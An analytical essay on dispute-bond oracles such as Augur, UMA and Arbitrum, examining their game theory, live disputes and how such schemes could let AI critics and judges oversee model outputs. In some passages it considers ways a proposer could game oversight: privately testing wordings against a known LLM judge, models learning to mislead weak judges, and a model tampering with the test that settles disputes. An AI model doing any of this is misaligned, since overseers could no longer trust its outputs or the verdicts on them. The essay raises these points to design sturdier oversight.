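Having money already staked in a dispute makes it more worthwhile to continue. Suppose a challenger staked 20 on one answer, somebody replaced it with a bond of 40, and the next bond is 80. If nobody else will act, the challenger loses the 20 for certain by staying out. Posting the 80 puts 100 at risk for a profit of 40, which is better than giving up if the chance of winning is above 57%. A newcomer would need 71%. The calculation is the same for someone backing a wrong answer, so an overseer shouldn't read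 rising bonds as a sign that both sides are becoming more certain. They may just be protecting what they have already staked.

### What "dominant" means here

Williams and Peterson call disputing a false outcome "dominant", but their proof supports a narrower claim than the word may suggest. It does not show that honesty is the best policy in the whole game, whatever anyone else does.

The argument for disputing applies only once play has reached a particular round with a false outcome standing. Game theorists call this conditional dominance. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (Schipper, 2023) illustrates it with a game in which Rowena moves first, and one of her moves gives Colin an extra option that is then clearly his best. A plan for Colin that ignores this option is strictly worse once she has made that move, but not in the game as a whole, because she may never make it.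 Likewise, a plan to stay silent in round five of a dispute is bad if a false outcome reaches that round, but makes no difference if the dispute ends in round one.

The word also applies only to the zero-stake challenger. A footnote in the proof extends it to all token holders, including those with large stakes on the false outcome. But those holders prefer to dispute only because they are certain that somebody else will, so disputing is their best response to that belief. If their belief drops below the thresholds above, they no longer have a reason to dispute. Common knowledge keeps them certain, and it can fail even when a willing challenger exists.

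The proof's claim that disputing is best "no matter what other reporters choose to do" is slightly too strong before the last round, even for a zero-stake challenger. The proof considers only one false outcome, but a question whose possible answers are Yes, No and Invalid has two. Suppose the truth is Yes, the proposer has put 10 on No, and another player is about to put 20 on Invalid. The challenger can put 20 on Yes now and gain 8, or wait, put 40 on Yes in the next round and gain 16. Waiting is better against this opponent, so disputing at once is not dominant. The equilibrium survives because the opponent is making a mistake. They lose 20 on Invalid and can recover at most 16.

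The published peer review does not settle such details. In the open review of Williams and Peterson, one reviewer recommended publication but could not fully confirm the game theory. The other called it sound but suggested dropping the sections on dispute rounds to give the paper a clearer focus. Williams and Peterson kept them so later researchers could see what each part of the mechanism contributes.

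The claim holds up well in the last round. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter test, under which a strategy is obviously dominant if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. Li showed that these are the strategies that someone with limited reasoning ability can recognise as safe. For a challenger with no tokens in the dispute, the worst result of trying to dispute is that somebody else posts the bond first, and the challenger neither gains nor loses anything. Staying out can't do better than that, so trying to dispute passes Li's test, provided that the fork is certain to be honest. If the fork might go wrong, the worst result is losing the whole bond, and trying to dispute fails the test.

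The fork has no such guarantee. Williams and Peterson say that no player has a strictly dominant strategy in the game in A0, which supplies the fork. Reporting the truth is best only if whoever pays for the next question will punish false reports, and within a single question the payer is indifferent between punishing liars and punishing truth-tellers. The equilibrium in Theorem 6 is therefore unique only if we assume that the fork favors truthful reporters. Williams and Peterson leave open how to make honesty dominant for everyone, as well as the more modest goal of making it strictly better for the payer to punish liars.

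A learned reporter may also fail to follow a dominant strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this with auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the dominant strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. They told four language models what the item was worth, between $0 and $49, and all four bid too low, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30. Many of the models' written plans were to bid a little under the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bid.

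The models did better when the price rose step by step and they only had to decide whether to stay in, and their average shortfall fell to between $0.10 and $1.20. Prompting them to consider what their opponents would do made their sealed bids worse, raising the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. This suggests that a zero-stake challenger in the last round has the easier task, since it faces a yes-or-no choice and can ignore everyone else, while a model with tokens on the false answer has to estimate q.

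Stronger models may not need the help. Zhu and colleagues chose older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because these still made mistakes, and found that more capable models already bid close to truthfully. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes when it knew the item's value. A critic that has to work out whether an output is false has a harder task than these bidders did, and playing the game well does not make its estimate of p more accurate.

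## Choosing the final judge

The theorems about dispute bonds assume an honest fork, and their proofs work backwards from it. If players expected the fork to return a false answer, the same reasoning would lead them to defend that answer in every earlier round. The fork therefore determines what the whole game rewards, even if no dispute reaches it.

### Why a fork would be honest

Nobody stands above a fork to correct it, so it punishes a lie only if later users exclude the tokens that backed it from future fees. Williams and Peterson work out for A0 when that threat is enough. Let I be everything that the token holders together could gain from a false answer, including their bets. Let |T| be the number of tokens in the reporting pool, p the price of a token that stays in the pool, and p′ the price of one that users have excluded. The economic soundness condition is

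I < ½(p − p′)|T|

A false answer can win only if at least half of the tokens back it or abstain, and each of those tokens loses p − p′ in value. The right side of the condition is therefore the minimum cost of a successful lie. If there are 1,000 tokens, each worth $10 inside the pool and $1 outside it, the condition holds as long as a false answer would bring the holders less than $4,500.

By Theorem 1, if the condition holds and the oracle has returned the truth, whoever pays for the next question can do no better than to exclude the tokens that lied. The proof relies on the payer being indifferent, since they already have the answer and owe the same fee whichever tokens they exclude.

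Theorem 2 is about a token holder who owns a share r of the pool and expects the payer to exclude liars. Lying costs this holder r(p − p′)|T|, whichever answer wins. In the best case for liars, the owners of exactly half the tokens lie and split I, so this holder receives 2rI. When the condition holds, this is less than the loss, so the holder tells the truth. Theorem 3 combines the two results. If everyone reports truthfully and the payer excludes liars, nobody gains by changing their behaviour, and A0 returns the truth.

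The payment rule also defeats Miller's bribe, which cost the attacker nothing when it worked. Under this rule, a voter who lies loses p − p′ even if their side wins, so the attacker has to compensate voters even when the attack succeeds.

All of this depends on the payer, who has four plans to choose from, since they can exclude either group after a true answer and either group after a false one. Token holders do best by returning the truth only if the payer plans to exclude liars in both cases. Against the other three plans, they do best by returning a false answer. Because the payer is indifferent between the plans, each plan and the token holders' best response to it form an equilibrium. Williams and Peterson reply that users who expected lies would leave rather than pay, and that honesty is also an equilibrium when the game repeats. So honesty can last once people expect it, but the theorems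 don't show that people will come to expect it.

The proof also assumes that the payer loses whatever the liars gain. But a developer that wants to release a model might profit from a false finding that the model is safe, and would then have little reason to punish the reporters who supplied it. That developer should not control the final judge on whether the model is safe.

### Fees and outside bets

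Tokens are worth something because they earn fees, so the fees have to be large enough to make lying expensive. Suppose a betting platform charges a fee of x on every bet and asks n questions a year, each with I at stake. Token holders then collect nxI a year. If investors want a yearly yield of Y, they will value the whole pool at nxI/Y. When excluded tokens are worthless, the economic soundness condition becomes

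x > 2Y/n

Bettors must pay a fee of more than 5% if the yield is 30% and questions are monthly, but 1% is enough if the yield is 25% and questions are weekly. An oracle that answers a few very valuable questions is therefore much harder to secure than one that answers many small ones.

People can also bet on the oracle's answers elsewhere without paying it. If these outside bets equal those on the platform, the possible gain from lying doubles but the fee income stays the same, so the required fee in the first example rises from 5% to 10%. Williams and Peterson call this the "parasite problem" and conjecture that no public oracle can solve it. Judges commonly have a financial interest in the outcome in practice. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that some UMA token holders who decided disputed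 bets on the betting platform Polymarket had positions in those bets.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, object that when a token vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct answer, with no independent check. Attackers may lose money if the token's price falls, but that loss doesn't depend on how much they made from a particular bet. The paper proposes requiring a stake for each question. If a false answer could earn an attacker $100,000 and control of the vote takes half the stake, voters must put up at least $200,000. A second, trusted reviewer can then confiscate the stake behind a false answer. This ties the penalty to the possible gain, but the proof relies on the assumptions that someone always appeals a false result and that the reviewer always rules correctly.

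### What could replace the fork

A laboratory overseeing its own models cannot rely on future users to reward the truthful side of a dispute, so it has to name a judge. The main candidates differ as follows.

| Final judge | Main cost | Accuracy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Reviewers' time | Good on clear questions, uncertain on hard ones | Days or longer |
| Later real-world outcome | Bonds locked up while everyone waits | High if the event settles the question | Weeks to years |
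| Rerunning a computation | At least two full runs | Exact about what the program outputs | Depends on the length of the run |
| Proof checker | Writing a formal proof | Exact about the formal statement | Mostly the time needed to write the proof |
| Language model | Very little per question | Varies widely by subject | Minutes |

Expert panels can judge almost any question. Liu and colleagues used past data from Polymarket and UMA to estimate the cost of attracting enough voters to settle disputed bets. In 99% of the cases that their system could handle, rewards of about $120 were enough under their main assumptions, and the figure stayed below $500 when they assumed that checking was expensive. Those questions were about public events, and reviewing several thousand lines of code would usually cost more.

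Experts also make honest mistakes. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a proposal written with Kleros in mind, assumes that on hard cases a significant share of honest reviewers will disagree with what an honest majority would decide. A laboratory should pay its reviewers the same amount however they vote, so they have no reason to guess how the others will vote.

A later outcome is harder to argue with, but waiting for it ties up the challenger's money. If a successful challenge returns 40% on the bond and the challenger could earn 5% a year elsewhere, locking up the bond for a year raises the confidence needed to dispute from 71% to 75%. The laboratory can still act before the outcome is known. Liu and colleagues let a decision take effect at once and keep the voters' stakes locked during a review period, and a laboratory could do the same with bonds. However, acting on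 an answer may destroy the evidence needed to judge it. If a critic warns that a program will leak passwords and the laboratory rewrites it, nobody will see whether the original would have leaked them.

### Rerunning a computation

When a dispute is about what a program outputs, the judge can get an exact answer by running it. Refereed delegation spares the judge from repeating the whole job, which the overseer could have done in the first place. Two parties run the same program and report different results. Since they started from the same state, there must be a first step where they diverged. They send the judge hashes, which are short fingerprints of their intermediate states, and the judge compares these to find that step. The judge then runs only that step, which exposes at least one party's error. If the judge halves the disputed stretch each round, finding the step among a million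 takes about 20 rounds.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to machine learning for the company Gensyn. It first finds the training step where two runs diverged, then the first operation in that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Checking one operation takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The parties save only some of their intermediate states and recompute the rest during a dispute. With 20 saved states at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training run. Saving 100 reduces this to less than 1.1%, but the saved states then take up several terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

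The method fails if two honest parties can get different results, which happens easily on graphics chips. Computers round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Arun and colleagues wrote replacement operations that fix the order but run more slowly. On one high-end chip, a model with 1 billion parameters took about 60% longer to run or train. An 8-billion-parameter model took about twice as long to run and a little more than twice as long to fine-tune. The 2025 version guaranteed identical results only when each party used a single chip, which rules out training large models.

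Even with this overhead and two runs, the total work stayed below ten times that of the original computation. Proving cryptographically that someone ran a program correctly takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. But the method with a referee needs at least one honest party, because if every party lies, the referee rejects all but one of them and accepts a wrong result.

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and reports the results to it, uses the same idea with real money at stake. Its protocol, BoLD, gives anyone about seven days to dispute a reported result. Resolving the dispute takes up to seven more, so the longest delay is 14 days, provided honest parties can pay to take part. A dispute can span 2⁶⁹ possible points of disagreement, so the parties narrow it in three stages to a single step that Ethereum can check.

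Arbitrum recommended a bond of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) to report a result, 555 ETH for the second stage of a dispute and 79 ETH for the third. The bonds shrink by a factor of about seven at each stage, whereas in A2 they double. Arbitrum's bonds shrink because an attacker who makes many false claims at one stage can force honest parties to post as many bonds at the next, and defending costs less than attacking if those bonds are much smaller. Arbitrum calculated that an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every $1 spent on defence, even when Ethereum's transaction fees were very high. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would have required an opening bond of a million ETH.

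The opening bond also reflects the cost of the delay a dispute causes. In October 2024, a dispute could have stopped users from withdrawing about $3.4 billion from Arbitrum. At 5% a year, a week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million, and Arbitrum recommended a bond of more than $3.7 million. A laboratory could set its own bonds the same way, starting from the cost of delaying a release.

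Refereed delegation can establish that a developer trained a model as promised, that a model got a certain score on a test, or that a given input makes a program leak. When it establishes that a model produced a particular answer, that doesn't show the answer is true.

### Checking a proof

For mathematical claims, the final judge can be a proof checker such as Lean. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how persuasive they are. Until recently, writing a proof in the detail a checker requires was usually too much work, but AI has changed this. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages.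 Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The work also exposed an issue that human review had missed in a published argument for one of the theorems involved. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to prove the theorem by another route. A proof checker could therefore settle disputes over AI-written mathematics even when no person could review the argument in time.

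Bonds would still be useful here, because writing a formal proof takes much more work than checking one. A proposer could submit an ordinary proof with a stake and write the formal version only if somebody disputed it. The designer would have to specify in advance who must produce the formal proof and by when. Failing to find one doesn't show that the claim is false, so the verdict after a missed deadline should be "not proved" rather than "false". The last round would also have to be long enough to produce the formal proof, which took more than three weeks in Axiom's case.

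Someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches what the overseer asked. A checker can verify that a program never sends a password over the network, but the program might still leak passwords by writing them to a public file. People would have to agree on the statement before anyone posts a bond, because a side that chose the wording afterwards could make sure it won.

With an exact judge, the economic soundness condition matters much less. No amount of money will make a sound checker accept an invalid proof, so an attacker has to exploit a bug, block the other side's submissions or hope that nobody disputes the claim.

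### When the judge makes mistakes

Most of what overseers want to know has no exact judge. Suppose a challenger is certain that an answer is false, and the judge rules correctly 70% of the time. At a return of 40%, the expected profit on each unit staked is

0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.02

The challenger does better by staying silent, even though it knows the truth. If the judge were right 80% of the time, the same bond would earn 0.12 per unit on average, and at 90% it would earn 0.26.

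Challengers can learn which kinds of disputes a judge gets wrong, a worse problem that the judge's average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the judge is right in 95% of disputes about ordinary bugs but only 20% of disputes about timing bugs, which appear when two parts of a program run in an unexpected order. If two thirds of disputes are about ordinary bugs and the rest are about timing bugs, the judge is right 70% of the time overall. The table shows the expected profit per unit staked for a challenger who knows the true answer and expects the dispute to reach the judge.

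| | Ordinary bugs | Timing bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing a false answer | 0.33 | −0.72 |
| Disputing a true answer | −0.93 | 0.12 |

With timing bugs, a challenger profits by disputing true answers and leaving false ones alone. The proposer can foresee this and does best by submitting whatever answer the judge is likely to accept.

The proof of Theorem 6 allows this because it uses the truth only to predict how the fork will end. If everybody knows what the judge would decide, we can replace "true" with "what the judge would decide" throughout, and the proof still works. The players then submit and defend the verdict the judge would give, even when it is wrong. So the bonds cannot make the final answers more accurate than the judge would be after hearing the dispute, but they do mean that the judge rarely has to hear one.

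The mechanism is still useful if the judge is slow but reliable. A panel that needs a week to reach a sound verdict could guide thousands of answers it never sees, if challengers can predict its verdicts. Judges who are easy to mislead are dangerous, because the game then rewards models for learning to mislead them.

### Language models as judges

Language models are the obvious choice when there are too many disputes for people to settle. a16z crypto, the investment firm, describes a proposal to record the exact model and prompt on a blockchain when someone creates a bet, so that traders know in advance how it will be settled. Gensyn's *The Prediction Markets We Were Promised* suggests that everyone agree in advance to start with a simple program, move to a language model if the wording is unclear, and end with a panel of models. Gensyn argues that a procedure for settling bets must above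 all be binding, and that being correct matters less. That may suit bettors, who mainly need to know the rules, but a binding answer doesn't help an overseer if it is wrong.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from questions about public events. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 yes-or-no questions that Kalshi, a US betting exchange, had already settled. All three models saw the same search results, and each was right between 81% and 82.5% of the time. A vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.4% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 93% on sports to 66% on cryptocurrencies and 58% on companies.

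Voting helped so little because the models made the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been about 91% accurate, but it was only 82.9% accurate. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases that DeepSeek got wrong. Letting the models read each other's reasoning before a final vote reduced accuracy to 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. A designer should therefore choose models that fail on different questions and have them vote without seeing each other's reasoning.

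Kota also found that the panel was right 97.9% of the time on the 47% of questions where the models agreed with high confidence. Given the overall figure, this implies that it was right only about 70% of the time on the rest. Disputes are more likely to come from these harder questions, where a challenger who was certain of the truth would roughly break even. A judge's average accuracy on all questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it would settle disputes.

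Newer models have done better. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) used three copies of Gemini 3 Pro to settle 1,499 questions and brought in Claude Opus 4.5 when the copies disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the answers and found four wrong. Based on that check, the paper's estimated error rate is 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. If the rate were that low for disputed questions, most honest disputes would remain profitable.

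The same study found a weakness that matters more for dispute bonds, which is that the system missed two of the three questions, out of 100, that the expert thought had no valid answer. The Gemini copies alone would not have rejected any of the 1,499 questions. If a judge almost never rules that a question is Invalid, a challenger who correctly backs Invalid will nearly always lose the bond. That would be a serious flaw in a judge of AI outputs, because Invalid may often be the right ruling on them.

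Fixing the model and prompt in advance, as a16z crypto describes, also lets challengers run the judge themselves before they stake anything. This removes much of their risk and so encourages disputes whenever the judge is right. But a dishonest proposer can also run the judge, trying thousands of wordings in private and submitting one that it accepts. Keeping the judge secret makes such attacks harder, but honest challengers then know less about how it will rule. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and past rulings but keep the exact model private, and to let human experts overrule the model when a dispute is important enough to justify their time. The experts would then be the final judge, so challengers would have to predict their verdict instead of the model's.

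## What happened in live disputes between people

People have staked money on Augur's disputes since the platform opened in July 2018, and UMA has settled billions of dollars in bets for Polymarket. We can see from both platforms how well the proofs' assumptions hold when people own the tokens.

### An election result with two readings

One of Augur's largest early markets was on the question "Which party will control the House after 2018 U.S. Midterm Election?" Just before the vote, bettors had put 3,517 ether on it, worth nearly $727,000, according to CoinDesk's *US Elections Push Augur's Total Ether Bets Over $2 Million* (2018). The day after the election, The Block's *Results* (2018) put the total at $1.6 million, from about 360 people.

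The facts were easy to check. Chatham House's *Democrats win back control of the House* (2018) records that the Democrats gained 40 seats on 6 November and won back their majority. But the new members did not take their seats until January 2019, so the Republicans still ran the House until then. Someone who read the question literally could therefore answer "Republicans", while someone who asked what the bettors had meant would answer "Democrats".

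*Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* uses this market as its example of a conflict between the letter and the spirit of the rules. The dispute ended before it forced a fork, so token holders never had to choose between the two readings. Crowdfund Insider quoted Augur's developers as saying in 2020 that no market on the platform's first version had come near the threshold for a fork.

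Williams and Peterson's 2019 definition of truth doesn't settle such a case well. Everyone knew who had won the seats, but it was not common knowledge which answer was therefore correct. Under a strict reading of the definition, the True answer was Invalid, which few people betting on either party would have expected.

Better wording would have prevented the problem with Augur's question. The forecasting site Metaculus asked *Will Democrats win control of the US House of Representatives in 2018* and defined control as winning at least 218 seats. The question would close once reliable media had called enough races or, if doubt remained, when the new House elected a Speaker in January. In AI oversight, "Does this input make the program print a password?" is much closer to Metaculus' version than "Is this program safe?", which has the same weakness as Augur's question.

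A fork would have been a poor way to settle the matter. *Cryptoeconomic oracles*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes that holders who are unsure of the answer will not want to commit all their tokens to either side. If they stay out, an attacker can win with less than 51% of the tokens. Augur's 2019 rules give unsure holders a reason to take part by permanently locking any tokens not committed to a side. But these holders then have to guess which reading most other people will choose, which is the same voting game that bonds were supposed to replace.

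The forking proposal includes a gentler option for honest disagreements, in which each holder states how much support a breakaway fork would need before they joined it. Suppose three holders voted for the losing reading. The first has 10% of the tokens and would leave if at least 20% left. The second has 15% and needs at least 10% to leave, and the third has 5% and needs at least 40%. Together they have only 30%, so the third holder stays. The other two have 25%, which is enough for both, so they leave. A commenter objected that holders should care about which fork future users will choose, and that other holders' votes matter only if users follow them.

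### The fork that holders paid for

Augur went almost eight years without a fork. In June 2025 Micah Zoltu, a developer who contributes to it, proposed deliberately causing one. Omelchenko, in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support*, reported in October that Zoltu had collected 200,000 REP, roughly what an attack would cost, from people who accepted that they would lose it. Zoltu wanted to see the fork work in the real world and to remove inattentive holders. Augur had no active markets for the fork to disrupt.

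Augur's old interface no longer loaded properly, so Zoltu's team first had to build basic software for disputing and for moving tokens. The theorems assume that anyone who wants to dispute can, but most holders could not until the team had written that software.

The market concerned NASA's Artemis II mission, which did fly, according to Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II mission is headed to the moon!* Zoltu had expected the disputes to take 12 to 20 weeks, but Augur later described an eight-week contest in which holders staked against an "attacker". Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed*, a calendar of cryptocurrency events, dates the fork to 4 June 2026, after a final round that required 275,000 REP.

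These sums fit Augur's bond formula. If two answers keep replacing each other, the side that posts the last bond stakes about 367,000 REP in total, and the other side about 183,500. Zoltu's fund could cover every bond on the losing side but not the last bond. So if the dispute followed this path, other holders staked about 367,000 REP on the true answer and earned about 147,000 newly created tokens as their 40% return. MarketBeat's *Augur Crypto Price Prediction, Value and Chart (REP)* gives a price of $0.88 on 5 June, which makes the false side's loss about $161,000.

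Holders then had 60 days to move their tokens to the outcome they thought was true. CoinGecko's *Convert AUGUR to Norwegian Krone (REPV2_YES_1 to NOK)* lists 3 August, 60 days after 4 June, as the end of migration and 6.546 million tokens on Yes. Excluding newly created tokens, about 6.4 million were moved there by holders, or 58% of the original 11 million.

There is no reliable account of what happened to the other 42% of tokens. If the false side backed No, its bonds account for 1.7% of all tokens. Holders either moved the remaining 40% or so to No or Invalid, or never moved them. The total is also uncertain, because in May The Bitcoin Street Journal listed only 8.17 million tokens as available, without explaining why. By that count, about 78% went to Yes.

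Low turnout makes an attack cheaper than the economic soundness condition implies. Williams and Peterson count the losses of everyone who lies or abstains as the cost of a false answer. But people who have forgotten about their tokens will not act to save them, and their losses cost the attacker nothing. If 40% of tokens never move, an attacker needs just over 30% of the total to outvote the rest, and so loses about 30% of the pool's value instead of the 50% assumed in the condition.

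An actual attacker would give no warning, and so might face even fewer active holders. Zoltu announced the test a year before the fork, and Augur publicised it repeatedly.

Some holders also had enough tokens to decide a dispute by themselves. The Lituus Foundation, which now oversees Augur's development, says in *Our Work On Augur* that it had increased its holding from about 250,000 to over 550,000 REP by July 2025. That would have been far more than enough to pay for all the bonds on the true side. The foundation said it would not take part in Zoltu's fork, but a dispute that depends on whether one rich holder takes part differs greatly from the open contest in the proof.

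Prices after the fork only partly fit the theory. The Yes token traded between $0.84 and $0.92 on 18 September, close to the old token's price on 5 June. There were fewer Yes tokens, so their total value was about 40% lower than that of the old tokens. By November the Yes token's price was about $0.76, according to CoinGecko's *AUGUR REPV2_YES_1 Price*, and only $242 worth was traded in a day. The price later fell to about $0.60.

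Old tokens whose owners missed the deadline should be worthless, since they can never move to any outcome. CoinMarketCap's *Augur price* shows that they fell to $0.16 on 1 October but later lists them at $0.59. I would not read much into the later price, because no trading was recorded that day. The economic soundness condition depends mainly on the loss in value of tokens that backed No.

The people funding the false side of the fork expected to lose, and no active bets depended on the result, so an Augur article syndicated by The Defiant was too generous in describing the fork as a test under "real economic conditions". Holders showed that, with months of notice, enough of them could agree on an obvious fact and move their tokens. An attacker who hopes to profit would choose a less obvious question, place large bets elsewhere and save money for the later rounds.

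### Contested answers on Polymarket

UMA's disputes have involved much more money. In March 2025, people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Ukraine had not agreed, but UMA's vote settled the market as "yes", with one large holder casting about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket called the result "unprecedented". Ethernal, which makes software for exploring blockchains, notes that nobody had exploited a bug and that the oracle had worked as designed.

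In a separate post, Ethernal values all of UMA's tokens at about $50 million. If users had made every token that backed a lie worthless, a false answer would have cost its supporters and abstainers at least $25 million, far more than the $7 million at stake. But UMA's users have no way to exclude such tokens from future rewards. A holder with a quarter of the tokens, worth about $12.5 million, who stood to win the full $7 million would have profited unless the token price fell by more than 56%.

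Ethernal also says that UMA did not penalise incorrect votes, but according to UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025), voters lose part of their stake when they vote inaccurately. The penalty would not have helped here anyway, because UMA judges accuracy by the majority, so voters who told the truth lose stake when a false answer wins.

Other disputes were about what a question's wording meant. Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. According to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, the answer was first "yes", after news outlets published pictures of him in formal clothes. UMA's token holders then voted to change it to "no", on the grounds that UMA had once ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. People had traded more than $240 million on the question, counting the same money each time it changed hands.

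Everyone could see the clothes, so better evidence would not have settled the dispute. A challenger who knew the earlier ruling could have predicted this one, but someone who relied only on the question and the photographs might well have lost their bond.

Gensyn describes another failure that a vote could not easily have fixed. In April 2026, a market on the temperature in Paris relied on one airport sensor, whose readings differed from those of all the city's other weather sources. A trader made more than $21,000, and the authorities began to investigate whether somebody had tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. If the rules define the truth as whatever a sensor shows, a challenger who knows the real temperature has no grounds for a dispute. A challenger would face the same problem if an AI model could interfere with the test its overseer had chosen to settle disputes.

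In August 2025, UMA's token holders passed UMIP-189, which allows only approved accounts to propose answers to Polymarket's questions. Anyone can still dispute those answers. The change should reduce careless and premature proposals, but it does not change who votes, so token holders can still decide questions they have bet on.

The price of UMA's token is also becoming a less reliable guide to the cost of an attack. In August 2026, CF Benchmarks' *Notice of the Demising of Certain CF Settlement Prices and Spot Rates* (2026) announced the end of its UMA price index because too few people were trading the token. With so little trading, someone trying to buy a quarter of the votes would drive the price up. Someone who already owned that many tokens would have trouble selling them after a scandal, which should discourage lying, but they might also lend the tokens or accept payment for their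 vote.

### What a low dispute rate means

UMA reported in April 2025 that 98.6% of the questions submitted to it had settled without a dispute, including the market on the 2024 US presidential election. It says it secured over $3.6 billion in that market. UMA concluded from the overall rate that honesty was "statistically the most profitable strategy".

The share of answers that go undisputed doesn't show how many were correct. Suppose an oracle settles 10,000 questions and challengers dispute 140 of the answers, all of them false. The undisputed share is 98.6% whether those were the only false answers or challengers missed another 360. UMA compares its undisputed share with a separate estimate that well-designed oracles are 99.28% reliable, but the two figures measure different things.

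A false answer can go undisputed because nobody checked it, or because the people who did were too unsure to stake money. At the 50% return in UMA's example, disputing pays only for someone more than two thirds sure of winning. People may also stay silent because they expect the voters to get it wrong, which would be a reasonable fear after the Ukraine market. To find the true error rate, someone independent would have to check a random sample of the undisputed answers.

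A high dispute rate would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that proposers were lying or that the questions were badly worded.

### Augur's proposed replacement

In January 2026 the Lituus Foundation published a white paper for a new oracle, Augur Lituus. Its main change, described in The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*, would be to create and auction new REP tokens after a fork. An attacker who had bought enough tokens to win the fork would then have to buy control again at the auction. The white paper estimates that an attack would cost about 134% of the value of all REP, up from about 92% under the earlier design.

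If many holders never move their tokens, as may have happened in 2026, the oracle could use the auction to sell replacements to people who are paying attention. But honest buyers would need enough money to outbid the attacker, and they would bid only if they expected the true side to keep its users.

The white paper also claims that the design makes truth-telling a "strictly dominant strategy equilibrium". That would require truth-telling to pay better whatever anyone else did, and it doesn't. If a token is worth $1 on the side of the fork that future users choose and nothing on the other side, a token on the true side is worth nothing when those users choose the false one.

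| Where future users go | Value of a token on the true outcome | Value of a token on a false outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | $1 | $0 |
| The false outcome | $0 | $1 |

Truth-telling is better in the top row and worse in the bottom one. The white paper rules out the bottom row by assuming that the network's value depends on "maintaining a sustained truthful equilibrium". That assumption is reasonable when the facts are obvious, since few people would pay for an oracle that says Artemis II never flew. But honesty is still the best choice only if users are expected to reward it, which is the weaker result Williams and Peterson proved for A0. On a question like the one about the House in 2018, each side could sincerely expect users to follow it.

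In July 2025 the foundation reported that it had stopped building AugurCP, an earlier prototype, after finding this kind of mistake, a critical flaw in the prototype's game theory.

All the tokens on Yes were worth about $5 million in November 2026. Even if the 134% estimate is right, an attack would have cost about $6.7 million, less than the $7 million at stake in the Ukraine market alone.

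## What a model can stake

The players in Williams and Peterson's proof value every token equally and can always afford the next bond. A model owns nothing, so a designer who wants it to play this game has to give it something to lose. There are four main candidates.

| Stake | Who bears the loss | When the loss changes the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | The model, through changes to its weights | Throughout training, but not afterwards |
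| Points carried across questions | The model's account | Only if training or the prompt makes the balance matter |
| Influence over later answers | The model, and anyone who benefits from its influence | Only if training spans many questions |
| The operator's money | The operator | Only if the operator retrains, re-prompts or replaces the model |

Training reward is the only stake that acts on the model directly. If a dispute reduces the reward by 20 points, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make similar disputes less likely. Developers usually freeze the weights before deploying a model. After that, telling the model it has lost 20 points only adds a line to its prompt.

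Points and influence can help an overseer even if they never change how the model behaves. A critic that keeps losing disputes runs out of points and can no longer post bonds. An overseer can also give less weight to a proposer whose answers are often overturned, much as users in the 2019 game stop paying fees to tokens that backed a lie. But these losses deter a model only if its training covers long runs of questions, so that a lie on one question reduces its reward on later ones. A developer might reasonably avoid such training, because it teaches the model to value having influence over its overseer's decisions.

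### One disputed answer as training reward

Suppose a proposer stakes 10, a challenger can dispute with a bond of 20, and any dispute goes straight to the final judge. With a return of 40%, the rewards are as follows. The judge's column assumes the developer already knows the answer and can grade the ruling.

| What happens | Proposer | Challenger | Final judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, no dispute | 0 | 0 | Not called |
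| False answer, no dispute | 0 | 0 | Not called |
| False answer, disputed, judge overturns it | −10 | +8 | +1 |
| False answer, disputed, judge upholds it | +4 | −20 | −1 |
| True answer, disputed, judge upholds it | +4 | −20 | +1 |
| True answer, disputed, judge overturns it | −10 | +8 | −1 |

The judge's reward must not depend on the size of the bonds or on which side wins. A judge that is a person or a fixed program needs no training reward.

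The first two rows are identical, so a challenger that stays silent gets no signal about whether it missed an error. This could stall training early. If a new critic wins fewer than 71% of its disputes, disputing lowers its reward on average, and training pushes it towards silence. Once it stops disputing, it receives no rewards that could train it to start again.

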